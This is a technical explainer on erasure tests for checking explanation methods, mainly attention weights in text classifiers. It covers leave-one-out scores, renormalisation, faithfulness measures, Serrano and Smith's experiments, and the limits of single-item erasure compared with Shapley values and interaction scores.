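# Erasure tests for explanation methods: zeroing attended items and counting removals until the decision changes

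## What is an erasure test, and what is it meant to show?

In an erasure test, the experimenter removes part of a machine-learning model's input, or part of the model's internal representation of that input, then runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one. Researchers use such tests mostly to check explanations. If an explanation marks certain parts as the important ones, removing them should change the output. The method developed around text classifiers, which assign a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the star rating of a review or the topic of a question.

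Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative, and an explanation method highlights the words "dull", "wooden" and "predictable". The highlighting doesn't show that the classifier relied on these words, even if a person would have picked the same ones. An erasure test deletes them and runs the classifier again. If the label turns positive, the classifier did depend on them. If the label stays negative with nearly the same confidence, the highlighting may be wrong. Or the rest of the review may have been negative enough to produce the label by itself, in which case the three words could have contributed in a way this one deletion can't reveal.

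### Inside the classifier

A classifier of this sort outputs a probability for each class. The probabilities add up to 1 and together form the output distribution. For a five-star rating, the classifier might give two stars a probability of 0.6, one star 0.25, and the other three ratings 0.15 in total. The class with the highest probability is the top class, which in practice is the model's decision. An erasure may change the probabilities but leave two stars as the top class. If another class becomes the top class, the change is called a decision flip.

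The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In most models, an encoder then updates each vector using the tokens around it, which researchers call contextualisation. Afterwards, the vector at the position of "wooden" may also contain information about "acting".

That leaves one vector per token, and the classifier needs a single vector for the whole text. An attention layer does the merging. In the version that Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, put to the test, the layer first computes a score s for each vector h, using parameters that it learned in training. It then turns the scores into weights and adds up the weighted vectors:

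weight of item i: α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

output of the layer: Σ_i α_i h_i

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in weight. The layer's attended items are the vectors it weights and sums, which need not represent tokens. For example, a hierarchical attention network, a common design for classifying documents, uses one attention layer to combine words into sentence vectors and another to combine those into a document vector. The attended items of the last layer are therefore sentences.

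### Why attention weights look like an explanation

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to language processing in their work on machine translation. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) reproduces the picture that made it popular, a grid with English words along one side, French words along the other, and a shade of grey for each attention weight. The grid shows the model matching words across the two languages, even where French reverses the order, as in "European Economic Area". Anyone who knows both languages can check these matches.

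Researchers also adopted pictures of attention weights to explain text classifiers, but without checking those explanations. *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017) recommends hierarchical attention networks partly because, it says, their weights over words and sentences give insight into how the classifier decides, whereas other methods act as black boxes. *Interpretable Structure-aware Document Encoders with Hierarchical Attention* (2019) uses the example of a Wikipedia article that the model correctly classified as being about an artist. The section headed "Career" received the largest weight, and the paper concludes that such a picture shows which parts of a document influence the prediction.

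The inference has some basis, because the weight multiplies the vector, and an item with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the sum. Serrano and Smith describe it as an importance ranking, in which people presume that item i mattered more to the output than item j if i has a higher weight. But the weight doesn't reflect what happens before or after the multiplication. A vector that raises the scores of all the classes equally can have a large weight without changing the decision. And because of contextualisation, a large weight on the vector at "wooden" is not necessarily a large weight on the word "wooden". Serrano and Smith deliberately set contextualisation aside and asked only whether the weights correctly rank the attended items' importance to the later layers, which they describe as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. Jain and Wallace, working independently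 in the same year, asked whether attention explains the model's decision as a whole.

People still look at attention this way. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several tools for visualising attention in language models, but cautions that the weights may not identify the explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly dealt with classifiers.

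### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a second system trained on human-written explanations could generate a paragraph justifying each of the model's predictions. The paragraphs would sound right, but they might have nothing to do with how the model made those predictions.

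They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because one that looked odd would put the judge on guard. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add the example of a clinician who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. They also point out that American creditors who refuse a loan are legally required to send the applicant the principal reasons on which the decision was actually based. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, argue that the gap between convincing and faithful explanations is wider in language models than in simpler models.

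People can't reliably say whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people doesn't show that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions even though the highlights within each category were random.

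Evidence about how a model makes a decision has to come from its behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe this process directly, which leaves researchers with proxies for faithfulness, each with its own assumptions. An erasure test is one of these proxies.

It has a convenient property: it needs no true labels. The comparison is between the model's output before the erasure and its output after, and whether the original output was correct doesn't enter into it. Say a classifier reads an admiring review of a film about a dreadful war and wrongly calls the review negative. An explanation that highlights "dreadful" may be perfectly faithful, and if deleting the word turns the label positive, the test supports it. Serrano and Smith count such a model as interpretable, its mistake notwithstanding. Jacovi and Goldberg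 go further and want correct answers kept out of faithfulness tests altogether, since they bring in human ideas of what the model should have done. (For anyone hunting errors, the faithful explanation of a wrong answer is the one worth having.)

### Making a score and checking a ranking

The same operation does two jobs, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Erasure can produce an explanation by removing one word, measuring how much the output changes, and treating that change as the word's importance. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, did this with a network that reads a caption and predicts the features of a matching image. The importance of "black" in "the black dog is running" is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between the network's final vectors for that sentence and for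 "the dog is running". In a caption about a pizza, "pizza" got the highest score, and removing it changed the best-matching picture from a pizza on a plate to a dining table with salad-like dishes. Many explanation methods elaborate on this idea. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 of them into one scheme, including the widely used LIME and SHAP. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results as a number for each feature.

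An erasure test can also check an explanation produced by another method, in which case the parts of the input are ranked before any are removed. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map, a text coloured by importance, as a claim about which parts of the input matter more, and erasure as a stress test of that claim. If the claim is right, erasing the top-ranked parts should change the decision and erasing the bottom-ranked parts should not. Serrano and Smith use erasure this way to test attention, and most of what follows concerns this use.

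A single study can use removal both to produce explanations and to test them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) does this when it tests explanations of large language models from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which are both built on removal. A good result is still informative, but it may partly reflect agreement between two ways of removing words. Attention weights don't have this advantage, because computing them doesn't involve removing anything.

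### What should be missed when it is gone

Both jobs rest on the same counterfactual idea, that removing something that mattered should change the result. Covert and colleagues trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, one of his five methods for finding causes, and to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, which means removing an event from a story and asking whether the ending changes. Here the question is what caused the model's output, not whether "wooden" acting makes a film bad.

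Intervening in this way can show whether a model uses a piece of information, which observation alone cannot. Belinkov and Glass complained that most analysis of language networks only found correlations, and they cited a translation study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues as an illustration. A simple classifier could read the right tense off the translation model's internal vectors about 90% of the time, but the translations themselves had the right tense only 79% of the time, so a model can contain information that does not reach its output.

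Erasing an input to see whether the decision changes tests whether that input was necessary, but an explanation may instead aim to identify what was sufficient. In logic, x is sufficient for y if x implies y, and necessary for y if y implies x. For a classifier, *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision. If a medical classifier judges a patient to be at risk, "aged 55 or over, with blood type A" is a sufficient reason when those two facts guarantee that decision whatever else is in her record. A necessary reason is a minimal set of facts that can be changed in a way that flips the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures a feature's necessity by varying it while holding the others fixed, and its sufficiency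 by holding it fixed while varying the others.

DeYoung and colleagues defined the standard versions of the two erasure tests. Here, p(x) is the probability of the originally predicted class, and R is the set of words that an explanation selects.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the prediction suffered when the words went. With sufficiency a small number is good, because the words held the prediction up by themselves. (The name invites the opposite reading.)

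In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "Dull, and not a masterpiece" a 0.95 probability of being negative. One explanation picks out "dull", and a rival explanation picks out "not".

| Word selected | p(negative) without it | Comprehensiveness | p(negative) from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

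Suppose a classifier labels a review negative because it calls a film "dull" and "not a masterpiece". Deleting "not" flips the decision, although the word alone is hardly evidence of a negative review. "Dull" alone is nearly enough for a negative decision, but deleting it leaves the decision unchanged. An explanation that picks "not" therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness, while one that picks "dull" scores higher on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can disagree in this way in general, and they conclude that choosing between them is not a neutral technical decision. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) argues that sufficient and necessary explanations are each often incomplete and that they complement each other.

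This difference matters most when the input is redundant. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sports in which several sentences mention sport, and any one of them would be enough for the classifier to choose the right topic. No single sentence is necessary, so erasing any one of them leaves the decision unchanged. The film review with the three highlighted words may be redundant in the same way. If the decision survives their deletion, the words were not necessary given the rest of the review, but the classifier may still have used them.

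Erasure is also a weaker test than the logical definitions require. R is a sufficient reason if the decision stays the same whatever the other facts are, but keeping R and blanking out the rest tries only one setting of those facts. R is a necessary reason if some change to it flips the decision, and erasing R is only one of many possible changes.

### Where the test came from

In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus covered patches of an image with a grey square to see how a vision model's prediction changed. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) distinguishes two counterparts for text: omission, which deletes a word from the sentence, and occlusion, which replaces it with a neutral stand-in such as a vector of zeros. Kádár and colleagues published their omission score in February 2016. That December, *Understanding Neural Networks through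 Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) made erasure a general method that applies to words, hidden units and single dimensions of a vector, and that can also search for the fewest words whose removal flips a decision. In 2019, Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, tested whether the widely plotted attention weights could be trusted as explanations, with Serrano and Smith doing so by setting weights to zero.

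## How does removing a part give it an importance score?

The most direct way is to measure how much worse the model does without the part. Li and colleagues start with a trained model and an example whose correct label they know. They take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. Call this number S. It is 0 when the model is certain of the correct label, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. They then erase the part, run the same model again without retraining it, and get a new value, S′. The importance score is the change relative to S, averaged over the examples:

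importance = average of (S′ − S) / S

Erasing a dimension of the word vectors, or a hidden unit (one of the numbers a network computes between its input and output), means setting it to 0. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and erasing a word lowers this to 0.5. S, the negative natural log of that probability, rises from 0.22 to 0.69. Dividing the increase by the original S gives the word an importance score of about 2.1 on that example.

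The paper prints this formula with the opposite sign. Its numerator is S − S′, which would give a harmful erasure a negative score. But the tables give large positive scores to words such as "masterpiece", and Li and colleagues explain that a negative score means the model predicts better without the word. The printed formula can't have produced those tables. It works out to 1 − S′/S, which never exceeds 1, and the highest score in the tables is 104. With the numerator reversed, the score is S′/S − 1, which has no upper limit and can't fall below −1. The lowest score in the tables is −0.93, so that fits. (The paper also calls S the log-likelihood, although its definition has a minus sign in front. That slip isn't the cause, because changing the sign of both S and S′ leaves the fraction as it was.)

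*Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020), a survey of explanation methods for text and time series, reprints the formula with the same sign error. Anyone who implements it as printed will rank the words in reverse order. The scores below follow the sign convention in the tables, so a positive score means that the erasure did harm.

### Scores for words in film reviews

Li and colleagues scored words in three networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive. They used a plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word; an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains; and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. The networks labelled 45%, 50% and 53% of the sentences correctly, respectively. A word's overall score is the average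 of its scores in all the test sentences that contain it.

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "masterpiece" | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| "greatest" | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.74 |
| "hated" | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| "disaster" | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

The top ten words for each network are almost all obviously positive or negative, such as "dreadful", "sweetest" and "pathetic". Li and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to such words and the plain network the least, presumably because gates help a network focus on them.

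The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret than their order. Because the formula divides by S, a score becomes very large when the model starts out nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 scores more than 100, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.35 scores about 1.1. So the figures for "masterpiece" don't show that the bidirectional LSTM depends on the word thirty times as much as the plain network does. Some of the gap may come from the LSTM's greater confidence, and a single sentence that the model classifies with near certainty can dominate a word's average.

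Li and colleagues used the negative scores to look for words that mislead the model. The most extreme score for the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in a negative review that calls a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. A score of −0.90 means erasing the word reduces S to a tenth of its value. If the model had given the correct label a probability of 0.10, erasing "revelatory" would have raised it to 0.79.

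They found four situations in which this happens:

- A word describes the film's story and not its quality, as "shame" does in one positive review.
- The context reverses the word's usual sentiment, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
- The word is hypothetical or ironic, as when a reviewer keeps thinking "i should be enjoying this".
- The word belongs to a concession, as "revelatory" does.

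A strongly negative score means that the model used the word and that the word pushed it away from the correct label. This kind of error analysis needs the correct label, but a test of an explanation doesn't. To explain the decision the model actually made, the experimenter has to compute S for the model's own top class. If the model had called the "revelatory" review positive, the word would then get a positive score because it supported that wrong decision.

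The scores also apply only to one trained model and don't show what the task itself requires. Li and colleagues showed this by training networks on eight tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, using 50-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained word vectors. Dimension 31 dominated the scores in almost all the tasks. When they removed it and trained new networks, dimension 26 became dominant instead. When they removed both, importance spread over most of the other dimensions. Accuracy on parts of speech stayed at 91% throughout. Both dimensions correlate with how common a word is, and the new networks evidently found enough information in the remaining ones.

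### The same score in current language models

Recent work keeps the comparison but mostly drops the division by S. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a method that takes the log-probability of a language model's response given all the passages in its prompt and subtracts the log-probability of the same response with one passage missing. The score is again positive when the removal makes the response less likely. The method doesn't require a correct label, because the response is the model's own.

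Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, remove one word of the prompt at a time and measure the change in the average log-probability of the whole response. They discard the sign of the change, arguing that a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. That is true, but without the sign, the score doesn't show whether a word supports the response or works against it.

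There is also some evidence that high scores identify words that affect a model's answers. A small model from the Qwen family answered 72.3% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Suppressing the highest-scoring word in the prompt lowered accuracy to 44.2%, most plausibly because that word was often a number needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was 73.5% when a randomly chosen word was suppressed instead.

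All of these are leave-one-out scores, which record the change in output after erasing one item alone. They take one extra run of the model per item, which requires a lot of computation for a prompt of many thousands of tokens. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, propose estimating all the scores together. If the model meets a stability condition, the number of runs depends on the accuracy the user wants and not on the length of the prompt. They tried this method on a small retrieval task.

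### Zeroing an attention weight

Serrano and Smith needed something narrower. They were testing the attention layer alone, so they left everything before it untouched.

The whole model runs once as usual and gives an output distribution, p. Serrano and Smith then set the weights of the attended items they want to erase to 0, and divide each remaining weight by the total of the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. They add up the same vectors with the new weights, rerun the classification layer on this sum, and compare the resulting distribution, q, with p.

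Dividing the remaining weights by their total is called renormalisation. If three items have weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 and the first is erased, the other two have less than a sixth of the total weight between them. Without renormalisation, they would keep these small weights, and the sum that reaches the classification layer would probably be much closer to zero than any sum it received in training. A change in the output might then be due mostly to the smaller sum rather than to the missing item. With renormalisation, the two weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the sum is again a proper weighted average.

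An experimenter can get the same result one step earlier, by changing the scores behind the weights. If the score of item k becomes minus infinity, its exponential becomes 0, and it drops out of both the weights and the total that divides them. For every other item i:

new weight of i = exp(s_i) / Σ_{j≠k} exp(s_j) = α_i / (1 − α_k)

This is exactly what zeroing α_k and renormalising gives. Software for attention models often uses this route under the name of masking.

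Partial erasure works the same way. Adding log λ to an item's score multiplies its weight by λ before renormalisation, and full erasure is the limit as λ goes to 0. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, use this to make a language model attend more to a key sentence. In selected parts of the model, they subtract log 100 from the scores of all tokens outside the sentence, which divides their weights by 100 relative to the sentence.

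*AtMan* (2023) points out that setting the score itself to 0 does not erase the item, because the exponential of 0 is 1. The weights in the example came from scores of 3, 1 and 0. If the first score becomes 0 instead of minus infinity, the first item still receives a weight of 0.21.

### Comparing the two outputs

Serrano and Smith compare p and q in two ways. They check whether the decision flips, and they compute the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It first averages them, class by class, into a midpoint m = (p + q)/2, and then measures the distance of each distribution from the midpoint:

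JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p_k log(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log(q_k / m_k)

The sums run over the classes k. JS divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when no class has a nonzero probability in both. With natural logarithms, the maximum is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Swapping p and q doesn't change the result. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses JS divergence for these properties to compare a language model's predictions with and without one sentence of a retrieved text. It found that removing the sentence with the highest divergence caused the largest drop in the likelihood of the answer.

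The two measures can disagree because a flip depends on how close the runner-up was, while the divergence depends on how much probability moved. In one case from Jiang and colleagues, a language model's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%, ahead of "significant" at 12.1%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" where it was, so the prediction flipped. If "complete" had started at 60%, the same loss of about six points would not have changed the prediction. Jiang and colleagues compute both measures, but they count a flip only if the word the model actually wrote was the top prediction before or after the deletion, which excludes flips between two other words.

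### A worked example with five items

This example uses an invented classifier that attends to five items and chooses between classes A and B. Its classification layer is linear, as in Serrano and Smith's models, so each item's vector can be reduced to one number, the evidence it provides for A over B. The attention-weighted average of these numbers is the margin for A. The probability of A is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), so the classifier chooses A when the margin is positive.

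The weights of items a to e are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and their evidence is +0.5, +4, +4, −3 and −3. The margin is the weighted sum of the evidence, 0.20 + 1.00 + 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.15 = 1.55. Erasing a removes its 0.20 from this sum, and dividing the result by the remaining weight gives a new margin of 1.35 / 0.60 = 2.25. The other rows use the same calculation.

| Erased item | Weight | Evidence for A | Margin for A | Probability of A | JS divergence (nats) |
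|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 1.55 | 0.82 | 0 |
| a | 0.40 | +0.5 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| b | 0.25 | +4 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.015 |
| c | 0.20 | +4 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.008 |
| d | 0.10 | −3 | 2.06 | 0.89 | 0.004 |
| e | 0.05 | −3 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.001 |

No single erasure flips the decision. The JS divergence still separates the items, and it ranks b first, although a has the largest weight. It gives a and c almost the same value, but erasing c weakens the decision for A and erasing a strengthens it. JS divergence is never negative, so it measures how much the output changes, but not in which direction. The margin or the probability shows the direction.

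It may seem odd that erasing a helps class A, since a's own evidence is slightly in favour of A. The reason is renormalisation. Item a takes up 40% of the weight and provides evidence of only 0.5, well below the average of 1.55. Once it is gone, the other items share its weight, and on average they favour A more strongly. In general, erasing an item with weight α changes the margin by:

α / (1 − α) × (margin − evidence of the item)

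Erasure with renormalisation tests whether an item supports the class more than the average item does. Without renormalisation, the margin loses α times the item's evidence, so erasing a would lower the margin from 1.55 to 1.35, and a would count as weak support for A. Both results are correct, but only the renormalised one compares a with the average item.

*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. When the discarded and retained vectors have similar averages, renormalising can bring the output back close to the original, even if the discarded vectors held much of the weight. In other cases it can move the output further away. For example, removing item a shifts the margin by 0.70 with renormalisation and 0.20 without.

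### When renormalising decides the outcome

In the example so far, renormalisation can't affect whether the decision flips, because it multiplies the margin by a positive number, which leaves the sign unchanged. It can affect the decision if the classification layer also adds a constant that doesn't pass through the attention layer. Linear layers usually have such a constant, called a bias.

With an added bias of +0.3 in favour of A, erasing b and c together leaves a, d and e, which contribute 0.20 − 0.30 − 0.15 = −0.25 and have weights totalling 0.55. With renormalisation, the margin is −0.25 / 0.55 + 0.3, or about −0.15, and the decision flips to B. Without renormalisation, the margin is −0.25 + 0.3 = +0.05, and the decision remains A.

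The remaining evidence is the same in both calculations and favours B. Without renormalisation, it reaches the classifier at 55% of full strength, and the bias outweighs it. Erasing more items moves the margin towards the bias alone, which determines the model's decision when there is no evidence. A decision may therefore be hard to flip in a test without renormalisation merely because the bias favours it.

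Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, tried both versions on a model that controls a robot arm in simulated kitchen tasks. In one version, they masked two tokens and let the other weights grow to compensate. In the other, they kept the weights and set the two tokens' vectors to zero. Over 250 episodes, the robot's success rate rose by 3.2 points with the first version and 2.8 with the second, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. These similar results are only weak evidence that the choice of version doesn't matter, since the model seems not to have depended much on reading those tokens.

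### Erasing the word or erasing its vector

Serrano and Smith erase a word's vector, not the word itself. Setting the attention weight on "wooden" in a film review to 0 doesn't remove the information that the encoder has already passed from that word to the other vectors through contextualisation.

Deleting the word from the text before the encoder runs removes that information too, but it can also change every other vector. The attention layer computes its scores from those vectors, so the weights change as well, and the new weights are not the old ones rescaled.

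The size of the difference depends on the encoder. In Serrano and Smith's models with no encoder and a single attention layer over words, each vector depends only on its own word, so deleting the word gives exactly the same result as zeroing its weight and renormalising. A convolutional encoder in the same design combines each word with at most two neighbours on either side, so a deletion affects at most four other vectors. With a recurrent encoder that reads in both directions, a deletion can affect every other vector.

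Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted tokens from the input because they take an importance score to be about the word itself. Most people read a heat map that way, so this is reasonable to test. It is also a more demanding test than one at the attention layer. If the words with the highest weights turn out not to matter, the weights may have misranked the vectors, or they may have ranked them correctly when the vectors no longer corresponded to their words. A test at the attention layer can't fail for the second reason, so it is more informative about that layer but less informative about whether to trust the highlighted text.

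Deleting a word has side effects. It can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and in a language model it shifts every later token by one position. Some experimenters instead replace the word with a neutral stand-in, but they must then decide what counts as neutral.

Jiang and colleagues score words by deleting them, but to suppress a word while the model answers the intact question, they set the word's keys and values to zero. In a language model's attention layer, a token's key helps set its score, and its value enters the weighted sum. A token with a zero key has a score of 0 and so keeps a share of the weight, but because its value is also zero, that share contributes nothing. The effect is close to erasure without renormalisation. Later tokens in the prompt also retain whatever they had already absorbed from the word.

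The choice made little difference for Jiang and colleagues' purposes. When they used zeroing for the scores as well, their method picked the same word to suppress in more than 90% of the questions, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The comparison covers only the word the method selects for each question, so the rest of the ranking may have changed more.

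## What does erasing one item at a time show, and what does it miss?

Erasing one item shows whether the output depends on that item while everything else stays in place. Each item gets its own score, which takes one extra run. But an item that the model uses can score zero if something else in the text provides the same information. Serrano and Smith began their tests of attention with single erasures, and in most texts the decision did not change.

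Serrano and Smith trained six classifier designs on each of four datasets, for a total of 24 models. For Yahoo Answers, the classifier sorts questions into ten topics. For the other three datasets, it predicts the rating of a review, on a ten-point scale for IMDB films and a five-point scale for Amazon and Yelp. Three of the designs have a final attention layer over sentences, and the other three have a single attention layer over words. Each group of three includes one design with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder, and one with no encoder.

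The single-item test uses every test text with at least two attended items. It compares the effect of erasing the item with the highest attention weight with the effect of erasing another item chosen at random. Each item is erased separately, and the remaining weights are renormalised.

### The most-attended item against a random one

If attention ranks the items correctly, erasing the most-attended item should change the output more. Serrano and Smith took the JS divergence after erasing the most-attended item and subtracted the JS divergence after erasing the random one. The difference was positive in the vast majority of texts. Nearly all the negative differences were close to zero, and they tended to occur where the two items had almost the same weight. (The sentence-level models for Yahoo Answers had more negative differences at larger gaps in weight.)

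Decision flips point the same way. These are the results for the sentence-level models with a recurrent encoder, as percentages of the test texts:

| Dataset | Only the most-attended sentence flips the decision | Only the random sentence flips it | Each of them flips it | Neither flips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
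| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two sentences could flip the decision when erased, it was usually the most-attended one, by about 3 to 1 on Amazon and 9 to 1 on IMDB. In each of the other 20 models, the most-attended item also flipped the decision more often than the other item.

This is an easy contest to win, though. Erasing an item with renormalisation changes the output of the attention layer by:

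weight of the item × (average of the other items − the item)

The average here uses the renormalised weights, and the formula is equivalent to the one given earlier for the margin. If two items differ equally from the rest, erasing one with a weight of 0.50 moves the output ten times as far as erasing one with a weight of 0.05. Erasing the most-attended item would therefore usually have a larger effect than erasing a random item, even if the weights were assigned at random. The gap is even larger in the word-level models, which Serrano and Smith attribute to a random word often having a tiny weight.

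A stricter test compares the most-attended item with one chosen for its likely effect on the decision. Serrano and Smith computed the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each attention weight, which measures how fast the probability changes when that weight changes slightly. They multiplied each gradient by its weight and erased the item with the highest product. In all 24 models, erasing this item flipped more decisions than erasing the most-attended item. The gap was small in some models, such as the sentence-level recurrent model for Yahoo Answers (10.8% against 9.2%), and largest in the word-level convolutional model for Amazon (35.4% against 8.1%). In at least 27% of those Amazon reviews, then, erasing the item with the highest product flipped the decision but erasing the most-attended item did not.

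The gradient without the weight did less well. According to the paper, its top item flipped fewer decisions than the most-attended item in 14 of the 24 models, but the paper's tables show fewer flips in 10 models and more in 14. Either way, neither ranking is consistently better at picking a single decisive item.

### Why most decisions survive

In the table above, erasing the most-attended sentence left the decision unchanged in about 86% to 91% of texts. Across all 24 models, the share of decisions that flipped ranged from 4.5% to 41.4%. Serrano and Smith were surprised that fewer than half flipped in the sentence-level models, which typically attend to ten or fewer sentences.

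The JS divergences were often small too. Even when the most-attended item's weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's, many of the differences in effect were close to zero. These differences clearly increased only at larger gaps, where one item had most of the weight.

The formula shows that erasing an item changes nothing if its vector equals the average of the others, however large its weight. Suppose a review consists of five equally scathing sentences. One of them has to receive the most attention, but the other four would produce the same rating without it. Serrano and Smith think this kind of repetition explains part of their result.

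A score near zero is therefore ambiguous. The item may have been irrelevant, or it may have had a backup.

### Two toy classifiers

Two toy classifiers show the problem precisely. Both output 1 for a negative review and 0 for any other. The either-word classifier outputs 1 if the review contains "dull" or "wooden". The both-words classifier outputs 1 only if the review contains both "not" and "good".

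The either-word classifier outputs 1 for the review "dull and wooden". Erasing "dull" leaves the output at 1 because "wooden" remains, so the leave-one-out score of "dull" is 0. The score of "wooden" is 0 for the same reason. Yet erasing both words changes the output to 0.

The both-words classifier outputs 1 for the review "not good". Erasing either word changes the output to 0, so each word has a leave-one-out score of 1. The two scores add up to 2, although the output can fall by only 1.

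*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the either-word case for two internal representations that play an identical role in a prediction. It concludes that leave-one-out scores carry very little information about importance when the output is all or nothing, as a decision is.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values correct the totals. They come from a 1953 paper on game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied ideas from game theory to single predictions, with the parts of the input as the players.

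The calculation starts with no items present and adds them one at a time, recording how much the output changes as each item arrives. An item's Shapley value is its average change over all the possible orders. With n items there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and v(S) stands for the output when only the items in S are present:

Shapley value of i = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(items before i, and i) − v(items before i)]

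A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over all possible orders, and two words have only two orders. In the either-word classifier, the first word added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. In the both-words classifier, the first word changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each word's value is again ½.

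The values now add up to the right total, but they are the same for two classifiers that work in opposite ways, so someone who sees ½ and ½ can't tell whether deleting one word would change the decision.

Another way of sharing credit doesn't necessarily help. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares attribution methods by the axioms they satisfy. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and symmetry requires interchangeable items to receive equal scores. The two words are interchangeable in each of the toy classifiers, so any method that satisfies both axioms must give each word half of the total of 1.

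### Interaction scores

What distinguishes the two classifiers is the way the words combine, and a score for each word has no room for that. An interaction score belongs to the pair. The simplest one compares the effect of both words together with the sum of their separate effects:

interaction of a and b = v(a and b) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the either-word classifier and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the both-words classifier.

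| Score | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output when both words go | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction of the pair | −1 | +1 |

A negative interaction means that the words overlap, so one can at least partly replace the other. A positive interaction means that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. If the interaction is zero, their effects add up.

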